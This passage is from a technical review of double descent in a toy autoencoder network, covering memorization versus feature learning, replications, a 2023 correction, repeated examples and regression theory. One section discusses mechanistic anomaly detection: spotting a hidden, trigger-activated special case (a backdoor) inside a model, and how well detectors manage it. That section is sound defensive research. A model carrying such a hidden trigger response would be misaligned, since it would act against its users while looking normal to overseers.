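where σ² is the variance of the noise, γ measures how strongly the training inputs cover that direction, and λ is the best penalty. Without a penalty, noise contributes σ²/γ², which becomes enormous when γ is close to zero. This happens when there are about as many examples as input dimensions, because some directions are then barely covered. The penalty keeps the bottom of the fraction away from zero, and since another example can only increase the coverage, the error can only fall or stay the same. The result has limits. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a case, with noise that varies between inputs, where even the best penalty does not prevent more data from hurting.

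They proved that any penalty stronger than the best one also prevents the bump in the basic setting. A smooth curve at m = 4 therefore does not show that the network has learned well. Weight decay strong enough to keep all the weights near zero would give a test loss of about 1 at every dataset size, with no bump and no features. Henighan and colleagues found that weight decay of 1.0 removed the bump, but did not report whether those networks learned to represent features when the dataset was large.

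### Whether the change in representation causes the bump

Test loss rises over the same range of T in which the network changes from storing examples to representing features, and this held across repeated datasets, but neither change may be causing the other. The researchers varied only T in the two-dimensional sweep, and by the time it reaches 5,000, a typical feature has occurred five times and a typical example overlaps with 50 others. More overlaps could make stored examples interfere with each other and raise the test loss, while more occurrences could separately make features easier to learn.

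Experiments with weight decay give some reason to think that the switch to features doesn't always come with a large bump in test loss. Jermyn trained networks with different rates of weight decay and found that the switch came at about the same dataset size each time. But in the networks with m = 4, the height of the bump depended strongly on weight decay. If both findings hold in the same networks, a network can make the switch with a large bump, a small one or perhaps none.

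A more direct test would keep the training set fixed and change only the solution. For example, researchers could start one network from a hand-built memorizing solution and another from a pentagon of features, train both on the same 2,000 examples, and compare their test losses for as long as the networks remained different. Henighan and colleagues did not run such a test, but their sweep establishes where the bump occurs and what the networks represent on either side of it.

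## Replications and the authors' later correction

Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, repeated the sweep over dataset sizes, and Henighan and colleagues published both replications with their paper. Both found the same change from stored examples to general features, but in Jermyn's networks it happened at a different dataset size. Six months later, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan concluded that poor training had caused the disorder at intermediate dataset sizes. They found that storing examples could still give a lower training loss than learning general features with up to about half a million examples.

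### Jermyn's replication

Jermyn trained networks with two hidden dimensions, using the published settings. The plots again showed polygons of examples for small datasets, a pentagon of features for large ones, and something irregular in between. However, the irregular range began near T = 100 instead of 700 and gave way to features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Test loss in that range rose as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. The largest bias norms were about three times those in the paper.

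Repeated runs gave the same differences, and Jermyn could not find their source. Henighan and colleagues suspected that the two setups differed in some training setting but did not know which one. They were not very concerned, because they cared about whether the transition exists, not exactly where it occurs.

That view is reasonable for the dataset sizes, but the gap in test loss is harder to dismiss. A loss of 1.01 is barely worse than outputting nothing, while a loss of 5,000 means the typical error is about 70 times as long as the examples. The hand-built polygon shows how such errors could arise. With 100 examples, the network subtracts a bias about 500 times the feature's value from a signal of nearly the same size, so a small change in the hidden vector changes the output a lot. If an unseen example landed 6% further out than a corner, the network would output the features of that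 corner's example and its ten nearest neighbours, and the output would be about 70 times too long.

Larger weights could therefore explain much of the difference in test loss. If a setting let the weights in Jermyn's networks grow larger, those networks could also have kept storing examples in larger datasets, which would fit the later switch to features. Larger weights less obviously explain why the irregular range would start earlier. Neither Jermyn nor the original team tested this explanation.

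### Hobbhahn's replication

Hobbhahn used a smaller task, with 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and S = 0.99 instead of 0.999, so an average example still had ten active features. The test loss rose and fell as before, but with datasets one-tenth the size. The features and hidden vectors formed very similar shapes.

Hobbhahn then gave the network separate tables of weights for writing and reading. The points still formed circles, so that shape doesn't require tied weights. Adding a ReLU between the two layers bent the circle into a horseshoe, because the biases pushed most of the circle into the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The test loss had a bump in this network too.

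In another variant, Hobbhahn trained the network to identify the largest feature in the input, using cross-entropy. This loss, the usual one for language models, penalizes a network for giving the right answer a low probability. The test loss again had a second peak, and the test accuracy curve was roughly its mirror image. Near the transition, the columns of the first table formed a square instead of a circle. With 500 examples, the network classified every training example correctly but no unseen ones.

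Hobbhahn concluded that double descent is "a fairly regular phenomenon" that should occur in many settings. These experiments support that conclusion across different architectures and loss functions, but they provide less evidence about different kinds of data, because the inputs were always artificial lists of sparse, independent features.

### What determines when features appear

When Jermyn asked what sets the dataset size at which a network begins to represent general features, Henighan and colleagues suggested two possibilities. The network might switch to general features when it can no longer store the examples in superposition, perhaps because weight decay keeps its weights too small. Or it might switch when each feature has occurred several times in different combinations. A feature that occurs in only one training example always appears alongside the same features, so nothing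 in the data distinguishes it from them. Once it has occurred in several different combinations, the network can learn it separately.

The first idea predicts that stronger weight decay will make the switch happen at a smaller dataset size. Jermyn's experiments with weight decay count against this, because the largest dimensionality of any feature jumped at about the same dataset size each time.

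How strongly this result counts as evidence depends on the weight decay rates tested. By the earlier estimate, the 50,000 updates can move a weight by about 25. Weight decay of 0.01 reduces that to about 22, and 0.1 reduces it to about 9. Below 0.01, changing the rate would barely affect how large the weights could become, so it could not move the switch even if weight size determined when the switch happens. The result also does not show whether networks stop storing examples for some other reason, such as too many overlaps between the examples.

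To test the second idea, Jermyn varied the sparsity. A feature occurs on average T(1 − S) times in a training set, so the switch should always come at the same value of this product. Networks trained at very different sparsities did begin to represent features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, which takes 10,000 examples at S = 0.999. The rule is approximate even for networks with nearly identical settings, since the networks switched at about five appearances in the original sweep and at about 20 in Jermyn's replication.

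Hobbhahn's result also fits, because features were ten times as common in that experiment and so reached ten appearances in a dataset one-tenth the size. But it doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because overlaps also built up ten times as fast. About 10% of Hobbhahn's examples shared a feature with any given example, compared with 1% in the original data.

The rule worked less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, where the curves for different sparsities lined up less neatly. It also does not explain why the largest feature dimensionality fell as datasets grew beyond the switch. Jermyn thought something more might be going on.

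### The July 2023 correction

The irregular middle range worried the team because a very simple network did not seem to fit their general account, that neural networks represent features as directions in superposition. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan therefore retrained the network with a range of learning rates, compared the training losses, and reported the results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023).

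They found that the memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and that the generalizing solution was better beyond that. They attributed the irregular behavior in the middle range to failed optimization, meaning that training had not reached the best available solution. They were now confident that directions in superposition fully explained the network.

| Result | Irregular middle begins (T) | Features take over (T) | Average appearances of each feature by then |
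|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep | 700 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Jermyn's replication | 100 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Lowest training loss, July 2023 | None | 500,000 | 500 |

Anthropic asked readers to treat these updates like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The new figures come with much less detail than the original paper, but they are the original team's correction of its own result.

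The three researchers called the change at 500,000 a first-order phase transition. Each solution has its own curve of training loss against dataset size, and the best solution changes abruptly where the two curves cross. The lowest achievable loss has a kink there but does not jump.

Elhage and colleagues had found a similar crossing in 2022. They trained networks with five features and two hidden dimensions and made one feature progressively rarer. The pentagon stretched at first. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, often failed to move from the worse arrangement to the better one, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result. The failed runs also showed the loss of each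 arrangement on both sides of the crossing.

They also warned that training is much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. The July update makes the same point and adds that training failures should be far less common in realistic models.

### Why storing examples remains better for so long

Even with 100,000 training examples, a network with two hidden neurons can do better by storing examples than by representing five features as a pentagon, because reconstructing five features perfectly reduces the loss by only 0.05%.

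Suppose the network instead stores 30 training examples with no features in common in a polygon and outputs zeros for everything else. The other examples produce zeros because sharing one feature with a stored example is not enough to produce any output. The network then reconstructs the 30 stored examples perfectly, which reduces the average training loss by 30/T.

At T = 5,000, that is a reduction of 0.6%, 12 times the pentagon's reduction. The two reductions are equal at T = 60,000. To match the pentagon at T = 500,000, the network would have to recover the equivalent of 250 complete examples. Storing 250 examples separately would take typical biases of about −850, far beyond what the original training schedule could reach. The better-trained networks must have had larger weights, recovered smaller parts of many more examples, or both.

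At T = 5,000, the networks that represented five general features would have fitted their training data better by memorizing it, but training did not find that solution. The ten-appearances rule therefore describes when this training procedure finds features, but features only become the best way to reduce the training loss at about 500 appearances.

Jermyn had earlier observed that, at T = 10,000, some networks learned general features early in training but had lost them by the end. Jermyn had no explanation at the time, but one would expect this if the pentagon is easier to find but a memorizing solution has a lower training loss.

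Chen and colleagues saw training move between solutions in a related way. With six features and two hidden dimensions, the loss would stay level and then drop suddenly as the arrangement of W's columns changed. The networks tended to move from simple arrangements with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. For example, a pentagon that ignores the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. If training ends while the loss is level, the network keeps the poorer arrangement, and the loss curve doesn't show that a better one exists.

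*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a more basic training failure in the same type of network. In one test, the network had 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so superposition was unnecessary. Yet when S was 0.99, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 updates. After 8,000 updates, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly, and an unfinished solution can look like a different kind of representation.

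### Clusters of examples

As the training set grew from about 1,000 to 500,000 examples, the better-trained networks increasingly stored clusters of examples with shared features instead of separate examples. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe this as a gradual change within the memorizing solution. They also saw examples arranged in "triangles" inside the clusters but did not explain why.

Clusters are a natural result of overlapping examples. The straight line that a shared feature requires is easiest to draw when the examples with that feature lie close together. Interference is also less harmful in this arrangement, because if two neighbouring examples both contain feature i, a signal for feature i that spreads from one to the other is correct.

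Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same benefit when correlated features share a space. They used the ReLU output model with words as features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia, where related words often appeared together. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

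For example, the network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the band members' names and other related words supplied part of the signal, and the network reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81% of the unseen passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias still stopped the network from outputting "Beatles" whenever a related word appeared without it.

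Prieto and colleagues also explain why weight decay favours such clusters. If a network represents d features separately and filters out the interference, the squared norm of W is roughly d. If the features are so strongly correlated that m dimensions capture most of their variation, the network can use those dimensions instead, and the squared norm is only m.

The comparison suggests that a network with two hidden neurons and thousands of examples would form clusters because it has very little space. But the two cases differ in what the clusters contain. Words about the same subject also occur together in new text, so grouping them helps with unseen passages. In the artificial data, features are independent, so two examples share a feature only by chance. A cluster built around one shared feature could still help with new examples that contain it, but one built around a particular combination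 of features rarely would, because that combination is unlikely to occur again. The July update classes the clusters as memorization but doesn't report how well they work on unseen examples.

The two solutions are also hard to separate clearly. For example, a direction that represents a cluster of 20 examples with a shared feature is somewhere between a datapoint feature and a generalizing feature. But the crossing in training loss suggests that the network does not move smoothly from one solution to the other.

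### Whether the bump survives better training

The correction doesn't change the finding that memorizing and generalizing solutions both exist. Jermyn and Hobbhahn found them independently, and the July update describes when each has the lower training loss. The number of examples at which the switch between them occurs is much less certain. It moved from 5,000 to 500,000 when the team compared the best solutions instead of those reached with one particular training schedule.

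The effect of better training on the bump in test loss is harder to judge, because the update reports only training loss. No one appears to have published a new measurement of the bump using networks trained this well.

At least part of the original bump at m = 2 may come from failed training. It occurred in the same range of dataset sizes as the irregular networks, which had not reached a good solution. A low training loss also does not require a high test loss. The network that stores 30 examples out of 5,000 and outputs zeros for everything else has a training loss of 0.994 and a test loss of almost exactly 1, with no bump. It is not the best memorizing solution, but comparing it with Jermyn's networks, which have test losses in the thousands, shows that memorizing solutions can differ greatly on unseen data.

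Research on simpler models provides contrary evidence. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, fitted images of handwritten digits with random feature models, in which only the output layer learns, and varied the number of features. The peak in test error shrank or disappeared when they used a low learning rate or large batches. In those cases, training had stopped at a higher loss near the interpolation threshold. When they trained ten times as long, the peak returned.

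The peak takes a long time to return because the training data barely vary in some directions near the threshold, and gradient descent makes very slow progress along them. This delays fitting the last details of the training set, and fitting those details damages the predictions. In these experiments, the models usually had to train 200 to 400 times longer than they took to reach zero training error before the peak came back. Liu and Flanigan therefore think double descent is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

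*On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) reaches a related conclusion for least-squares regression, that the peak comes from the optimization process if the labels contain no noise. The ReLU output model has no label noise because its target is the input itself.

If the same holds for the two-dimensional network, better training should make the bump larger. But the comparison is imperfect, because a different learning rate can lead that network to another solution, whose test loss could be higher or lower. A random feature model's loss has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, so longer training brings the model closer to the same lowest loss.

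The best evidence that the bump is more than a training failure is that it also appeared in wider networks (m = 4), which trained much more reliably. It also grew when Henighan and colleagues trained for longer, whereas a bump caused by unfinished training should have shrunk.

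## Networks that store repeated examples beside general features

The networks described so far mostly represented either training examples or general features, but a large model has to represent both. In the LessWrong discussion, Olah pointed out that a language model should be able to recite the US constitution and also learn patterns that apply to new text. Famous texts occur many times in the training data, and Olah suggested that this repetition makes part of a huge dataset behave like a small one. Jermyn had already tested the effect of repetition in the ReLU output model, and Henighan and colleagues published this extension with their paper.

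### A pentagon with one stored example

Jermyn trained networks with two hidden dimensions on datasets large enough for them to learn general features, and included extra copies of one example. Two or three copies made no visible difference. With T = 30,000 and five copies, the network placed the repeated example at one corner of the pentagon and represented general features at the other four. When Jermyn repeated several different examples, each took the place of one feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and represented none of the five features it would otherwise have learned.

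The hand-built polygon shows how a network can use both kinds of direction at once. The repeated example's ten or so active features together move the hidden vector all the way to its corner. About 300 other examples share one of these features, but that one feature typically moves the hidden vector only about a tenth of the way. In a pentagon, the biases suppress the output until the vector is 31% of the way to the corner, so these examples do not activate the stored example's output.

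### How many copies it takes

Jermyn explained the result by comparing how much each use of a corner reduces the total training loss. Suppose every active feature contributes about A to the loss when the network fails to reconstruct it. A feature occurs in T(1 − S) training examples, so learning it perfectly saves

A·T(1 − S)

An example has n(1 − S) active features. If it appears R times, storing it perfectly saves

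R·n·A(1 − S)

The second saving is larger when R > T/n. Sparsity cancels out because rarer features occur in fewer examples but also leave each example with fewer features to reconstruct.

In the five-copy experiment, T/n is 30,000/10,000, or 3, and a typical feature occurs 30 times. Five copies of an example with ten active features contain 50 feature occurrences, so storing the example saves more than storing a typical feature. Two copies contain only 20 occurrences, so storing the feature saves more. With three copies there are 30, and the savings are equal. This agrees with Jermyn's observation that two or three copies had no visible effect, if that observation came from datasets of about this size.

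The argument is rough, and Jermyn expected the true threshold to be some multiple of T/n. To find it, Jermyn trained networks with different values of R and T and recorded whether the repeated example ranked in the top 0.1% of examples by dimensionality. At larger values of T/n, the boundary between stored and unstored examples followed the line

R = 0.4 T/n

For a dataset of 300,000 examples with 10,000 features, the line gives a threshold of 12 copies. It underestimates the threshold at low values of T/n, where networks needed more than T/n copies. For the five-copy experiment, it gives a threshold of only 1.2. The results were also noisy, and Jermyn thought this might be partly because networks with two hidden dimensions are difficult to train.

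A multiple below 1 means the networks stored examples even when a perfectly learned feature would have saved more. One likely reason is that they could not learn features perfectly. A feature varies in strength and usually occurs with about nine others that disturb the hidden vector, while a stored example is the same every time. The ranking by dimensionality may also have counted some examples that the networks had only partly stored.

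Jermyn's experiments did not really test whether sparsity cancels out, because both setups had ten active features per example. One used n = 10,000 and S = 0.999, and the other used n = 1,000 and S = 0.99. T/n was therefore always one-tenth of the number of times each feature occurred, and a rule based on feature occurrences would have fitted the results equally well.

Near the boundary, some networks stored the repeated example during training and later lost it. Jermyn called these runs "near misses". They are the reverse of the runs at T = 10,000 that learned general features and then lost them.

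The rule also assumes that a stored example takes up as much room as a feature. That was true in these networks, but the July 2023 correction suggests that better-trained networks can store many examples in the space five features would need, so fewer copies might be enough.

Repetition matters in larger models too. Image generators are more likely to reproduce images that have duplicates in their training data, and *Position* (2026) reports that language models need substantial repetition to memorize text word for word. But the number of copies an example needs is different from the number of times a model must see it. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that classifiers needed fewer passes through a larger dataset to fit 95% of its labels. The number of passes followed a + b/T, where T is the dataset size. Every image in that experiment appeared equally often, so none had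 the advantage that Jermyn's repeated example had over the others.

### Rules and facts

In two dimensions, a model must give up a general feature to store an example. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies whether this trade-off remains when a model has more capacity.

In the model used by Farné and colleagues, each input is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the input's numbers. The remaining fraction ε of examples are facts, whose labels are random. Nothing in the training data marks which examples are facts. Farné and colleagues measured the share of facts the learner gets wrong and how often it breaks the rule on new inputs. Guessing would give an error of 50% on both. During training, facts are the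 same as label noise, but here the learner is supposed to remember them.

A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and memorize the facts well. If it matched the rule exactly, it would still get half the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Changing the penalty on large weights reduces one error but increases the other.

Farné and colleagues then analysed kernel regression, which predicts a label from the new input's similarity to every training example. It is equivalent to an infinitely wide network whose first layer is random and fixed. For their data, they showed that a whole family of similarity measures performs like

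K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs. It is about 1 for an input and itself, and close to 0 for unrelated inputs. With 1,000 input dimensions, a typical overlap between unrelated inputs is about 0.03, and its square is only 0.001. The first term carries information from one example to others, so it can learn the rule. The second is almost zero unless the model sees the same example again, so it can correct the label of one training example with little effect on other predictions.

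The second term does much the same job as a datapoint feature, but without a shortage of space, since every training example has its own adjustable weight. If μ⋆ is above zero, the model can recall every fact when the penalty is close to zero. How well it learns the rule depends on the balance between the terms. For squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the best balance:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

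When 10% of the labels are facts, this ratio is about 1.03. The model then recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel trained with squared error can. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, its output disagrees with the rule on 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If μ₁ is relatively larger, the model can learn the rule equally well, but only with a penalty that makes it get some facts wrong. If μ⋆ is relatively larger, it recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

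The relative gap grows with more data. The error of kernel regression falls in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the number of examples per input dimension, while the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/α. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes kernel regression 100 times as much data, rather than ten times. The slower rate applies to all the kernels studied with squared error. It is an open question whether any network can reach the faster rate while still recalling the facts.

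To test networks that learn their own features, Farné and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule to learn was how to tell cats from dogs, and the facts to memorize were random labels on 1,228 photographs of automobiles. They froze every layer of each network except the last, then fitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With an untrained two-layer network, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs got many of the automobile labels wrong. With a trained four-layer network, the best penalty still reproduced all 1,228.

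The last hidden layer of the four-layer network had only 432 neurons. When Farné and colleagues refitted the last layer of an untrained network of the same design, that layer could not learn all the random labels. Training must therefore have changed the earlier layers so that individual automobiles were easier to tell apart. Automobiles also look very different from cats and dogs, which probably made it easier to keep the facts separate from the rule. Exceptions that looked like ordinary cats would be a harder test.

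These results suggest that the trade-off in Jermyn's networks occurs because the networks have so little space. Farné and colleagues did not vary how often a fact appeared, so their results do not test the rule about copies.

### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, examined the internals of networks that had learned a rule and its exceptions. The rule was addition modulo 113, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and created the exceptions by replacing some of the training answers with random wrong ones.

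Test error showed double descent as the networks became wider. Once a network was wide enough to fit all the wrong answers, more width generally improved its accuracy on unseen sums. Stronger weight decay increased the width at which this happened.

Networks trained on correct sums solve the task with weights that rise and fall regularly as the input number increases. Each neuron's weights do this mostly at one frequency. Liu and Lu used this pattern to separate the rule from the exceptions. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in both its input and output weights, and removed all other frequencies.

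Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen sums. The removed parts had mostly stored the wrong answers. The network had learned the rule, but before filtering, these stored answers obscured it in the output. The rule was still by far the most consistent pattern in the data, because each sum had 112 possible wrong answers, and an example was 28 times as likely to have the correct answer as any particular wrong one.

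The same idea partly worked on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced its recall of the wrong answers from 100% to 36.8%.

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the two functions by selecting whole neurons. They ranked neurons by how regular their waves were, or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. This improved accuracy on unseen sums, but much less than filtering the frequencies across the whole network did. The rule was spread over many neurons, including some that also helped to store exceptions. One would expect this if the network used superposition, but Liu and Lu did not look for a separate direction for each wrong answer.

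They also found that networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones when every update used the whole training set. They reported a similar effect with handwritten digits, but that evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first pass. It therefore gave one of the nine incorrect digits about 97.1% of the time. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over those nine digits, it would match about 10.8% of them without having learned any.

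### Telling a special case from a mixture

Olah thought Jermyn's mixed pentagon was relevant to mechanistic anomaly detection, the task of recognizing when a model produces an output for a different reason than usual. A model could contain a harmful special case, such as a hidden response to a specific trigger, among many ordinary features. A detector would have to distinguish the special case from an unusual combination of those features.

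The pentagon shows why this can be difficult. Suppose the network has stored an example along spoke 2 and represents general features along the others. As before, features 1 and 3 together produce a hidden vector along spoke 2, 62% of the way to the corner. With the biases described earlier, the network outputs the stored example at about 45% strength, even though the input contained only general features. Here, the hidden vector's shorter length still helps distinguish the mixture from the stored example. Olah acknowledged that the problem is fairly easy in two dimensions, but argued that in a large network with many overlapping directions, a detector would have to know which directions the network uses.

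Another researcher replied that many promising approaches would not need to solve superposition in this sense. Training already finds weights that can use the overlapping features, so a similar process might also find an explanation of how those weights work. Olah answered that a detector that could identify whether a feature was active would still have solved the same problem in another form, because one could use its outputs to work out the directions.

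The researcher explained that a detector only has to recognize that something atypical is active, without identifying it or finding its direction. One could look for an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour on trusted inputs but not on a new one. If such an explanation exists, the new input is anomalous. The researcher acknowledged that searching for a new explanation for every input would be very inefficient.

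Olah's argument applies only to a detector that gives a separate answer for each feature, so it does not rule out this kind of detector. A single warning that covers every kind of special case does not show how many there are or which one is active.

The practical evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes tests of many detectors based on models' internal activity, some of which worked well on particular tasks but not on all of them. Liu and Lu's results give Olah some support, since they could separate the rule cleanly only when they knew which frequencies to look for. But they were trying to recover the whole rule, which is harder than noticing that a network has used an exception.

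## Why test loss peaks, and whether storing examples is memorization

In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) give an exact explanation of the double descent peak in linear regression. They write the error on a new example as a sum of products and show that the peak appears only when three factors in those products are large together. They then apply this result to the toy network and use it to question whether a network that stores training examples must do badly on new ones. A commenter on LessWrong had already raised a similar doubt with a different argument.

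### The error in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each entry of an input x by a weight and adding up the results. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row for each of T examples and one column for each of P weights, and let Y be the list of target values. With more examples than weights, an exact fit is usually impossible, and the weights with the smallest squared error are

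β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the smallest set, because every update is a combination of training inputs:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

The interpolation threshold lies where the two cases meet, at T = P.

Now let β* be the weights that would predict best on new data. Even these usually miss the training targets by something, so Y = Xβ* + E, where E lists the residuals, one per example. Putting this into the first formula gives

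β̂ = β* + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

The fitted weights are the ideal weights plus an error that comes entirely from the residuals. A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, shows when that error is large. It splits X into separate directions. Each direction r has a vector vᵣ of length 1 in the input space, a singular value σᵣ that measures how far the training inputs extend along vᵣ, and a list uᵣ that records how much each example contributes to that extent. The error in the prediction for a new input is then

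Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) (x_test · vᵣ) (uᵣ · E)

The factor 1/σᵣ is large when the training inputs barely differ along a direction, because only a large weight can turn those small differences into differences in the output. The factor uᵣ · E measures how closely the residuals follow those small differences, and so how much of the large weight is spurious. The factor x_test · vᵣ measures how far the new input extends along the same direction. If all three are large, the model extrapolates far along that direction using an incorrect weight.

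With fewer examples than weights, the error includes the same sum plus a second term, x_test · (Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X − I)β*, where I is the identity matrix. This second term is the error from directions in which the training inputs do not vary. The training data contain no information about these directions, and the model gives them no weight. The term is usually largest when there are the fewest training examples, so it does not produce the peak.

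### A line through two close points

A straight line has two weights, its height at x = 0 and its slope, so its threshold is two examples. Suppose the ideal line is y = 1 + x, each training point lies 0.1 above or below it, and we want to predict y at x = 2, where the correct value is 3. Each input is the pair (1, x).

| Training points | Smallest nonzero singular value | Fitted line | Prediction at x = 2 | Size of error |
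|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.1) | 1 | y = 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| also (0.1, 1.0) | 0.07 | y = 1.1 − x | −0.9 | 3.9 |
| also (1, 2.1) | 0.72 | y = 1.00 + 1.09x | 3.18 | 0.18 |

The second point makes the prediction worse. It lies so close to the first that the two residuals determine the slope, which is −1 instead of 1. In the formula, nearly all of the error comes from the weaker direction, where the three factors are about 14.2, 1.95 and 0.14 and multiply to 3.9. The third point lies further away and fixes the slope.

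Two points are not always this close together, but with many weights, something similar is very likely at the threshold. Suppose there are 100 weights and the entries of each input are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input then has a length of about 10. The first 99 examples span all but one direction, and the hundredth typically extends less than 1 unit along that direction. The smallest singular value is lower still, because it cannot exceed the distance between any one of the 100 examples and the space spanned by the other 99. Before the threshold, the data have no extent in the directions the examples don't span, and the fit doesn't use those directions. After the threshold, further examples increase the data's extent along the weak directions.

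The table below gives typical values for this case, from standard results on random matrices. The last column is the average squared error that the residuals add to a new prediction, if the residuals are random too.

| Training examples (T), with 100 weights | Smallest nonzero singular value | Added squared error, as a multiple of the residuals' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 3 | 1.0 |
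| 81 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | no finite average |
| 121 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.33 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dip in real data. They ran ordinary linear regression on three public datasets, covering life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes, and varied the number of training examples. In all three, test error spiked at the threshold and the smallest singular value was lowest near it.

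### Removing one factor at a time

If the peak needs all three factors, taking away any one should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the three real datasets and on artificial data whose targets came from a known linear model.

To remove the small singular values, they discarded every direction whose singular value fell below a cutoff. To keep new inputs away from the weak directions, they projected the test inputs onto the main directions of the training inputs. To remove the residuals, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every target with that model's prediction, so that a linear rule fit the data exactly. Each change on its own prevented double descent in all four datasets.

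The line-fitting example shows the same effects on a small scale. If both training points lie exactly on y = 1 + x, they determine the line, however close together they are. At x = 0.05, between the two points, the bad line gives the correct value, 1.05. If we discard the weak direction, the prediction at x = 2 is off by about 1.8, which is hardly better than the fit to a single point, but the peak is gone. Discarding weak directions prevents wildly wrong predictions but doesn't supply the missing information.

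This is good causal evidence. The formula for the error is exact for any dataset, so the experiments mainly confirm that the three factors occur together in real data. The datasets were chosen for easy access, but I see little reason to expect different results from similar ones.

### An error that plays the part of noise

The toy network has no label noise, but Henighan and colleagues suggested that compression has the same effect. Two hidden neurons cannot represent 10,000 features exactly, so every solution leaves some error. Schaeffer and colleagues agreed, and pointed out that residuals do not have to be random. For example, they fitted polynomials to the curve y = 2x + cos(25x). A polynomial with few terms cannot follow the rapid waves, and the part it misses has the same effect as noise.

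In the toy network, about 99.95% of the squared error remains even when the features form a pentagon. A network that fits its training examples more closely than the pentagon does is mostly fitting details that its two dimensions cannot capture in general.

Some other findings also fit the regression account. Strong weight decay removed the bump in networks with m = 4, much as a penalty on large weights does in regression. The hand-built polygon also has a rough counterpart to a small singular value, because its corners are so flat at T = 100 that small differences in the hidden vector cause large changes in the output.

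The location of the peak is much harder to explain this way. Suppose the hidden layer is fixed and we leave out the ReLU. Each of the 10,000 outputs is then a separate linear regression with three weights, two for the hidden neurons and one for the bias, so the threshold is at T = 3. The measured bump appeared with hundreds more examples than that. The ReLU accounts for part of the gap, because an output that should be zero only has to be negative before the ReLU, which is much easier to satisfy than an exact value. But exact recall fails by about T = 100, well below the bump in the original sweep. Jermyn's replication fits better, since its test loss began to jump at around that size.

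Removing the bottleneck instead gives a linear regression from 10,000 inputs to 10,000 outputs, with a threshold at T = 10,000. That is closer to the right range, but the best model copies its input perfectly and leaves no residual, so there is no peak. If we keep the two hidden neurons and the tied weights but drop the ReLU and the biases, the best fit projects each input onto two directions. The error of a projection cannot exceed that of outputting all zeros, so test loss could not rise above 1.

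The regression account is therefore proved for linear regression and for models that amount to linear regression on fixed features, including certain infinitely wide neural networks. The toy network is almost the opposite, since its hidden layer is two neurons wide and has to be learned, so the account is only a plausible analogy there. It explains why a non-random error can cause a peak, but it does not predict where the peak falls. It also does not cover the failed training to which the July 2023 correction attributed the disorder in the middle range.

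### Two matrices with the same spectrum

Henighan and colleagues proposed a "naive mechanistic theory" that models overfit when they operate on datapoint features instead of generalizing features. Schaeffer and colleagues thought the two formulas for β̂ made this distinction more precise but also weakened it.

The formula for scarce data contains XXᵀ, a table that compares every training example with every other. They likened datapoint features to this table. The formula for plentiful data contains XᵀX, which compares every input feature with every other, and they likened generalizing features to that one. The two tables have the same nonzero eigenvalues, namely the squares of the singular values. In the example of the line, the first two points give

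XXᵀ = [1, 1; 1, 1.01] and XᵀX = [2, 0.1; 0.1, 0.01]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The entries look unrelated, but both tables have eigenvalues of about 2.005 and 0.005.

The connection goes further if the fit includes a penalty λ on large weights, because then

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

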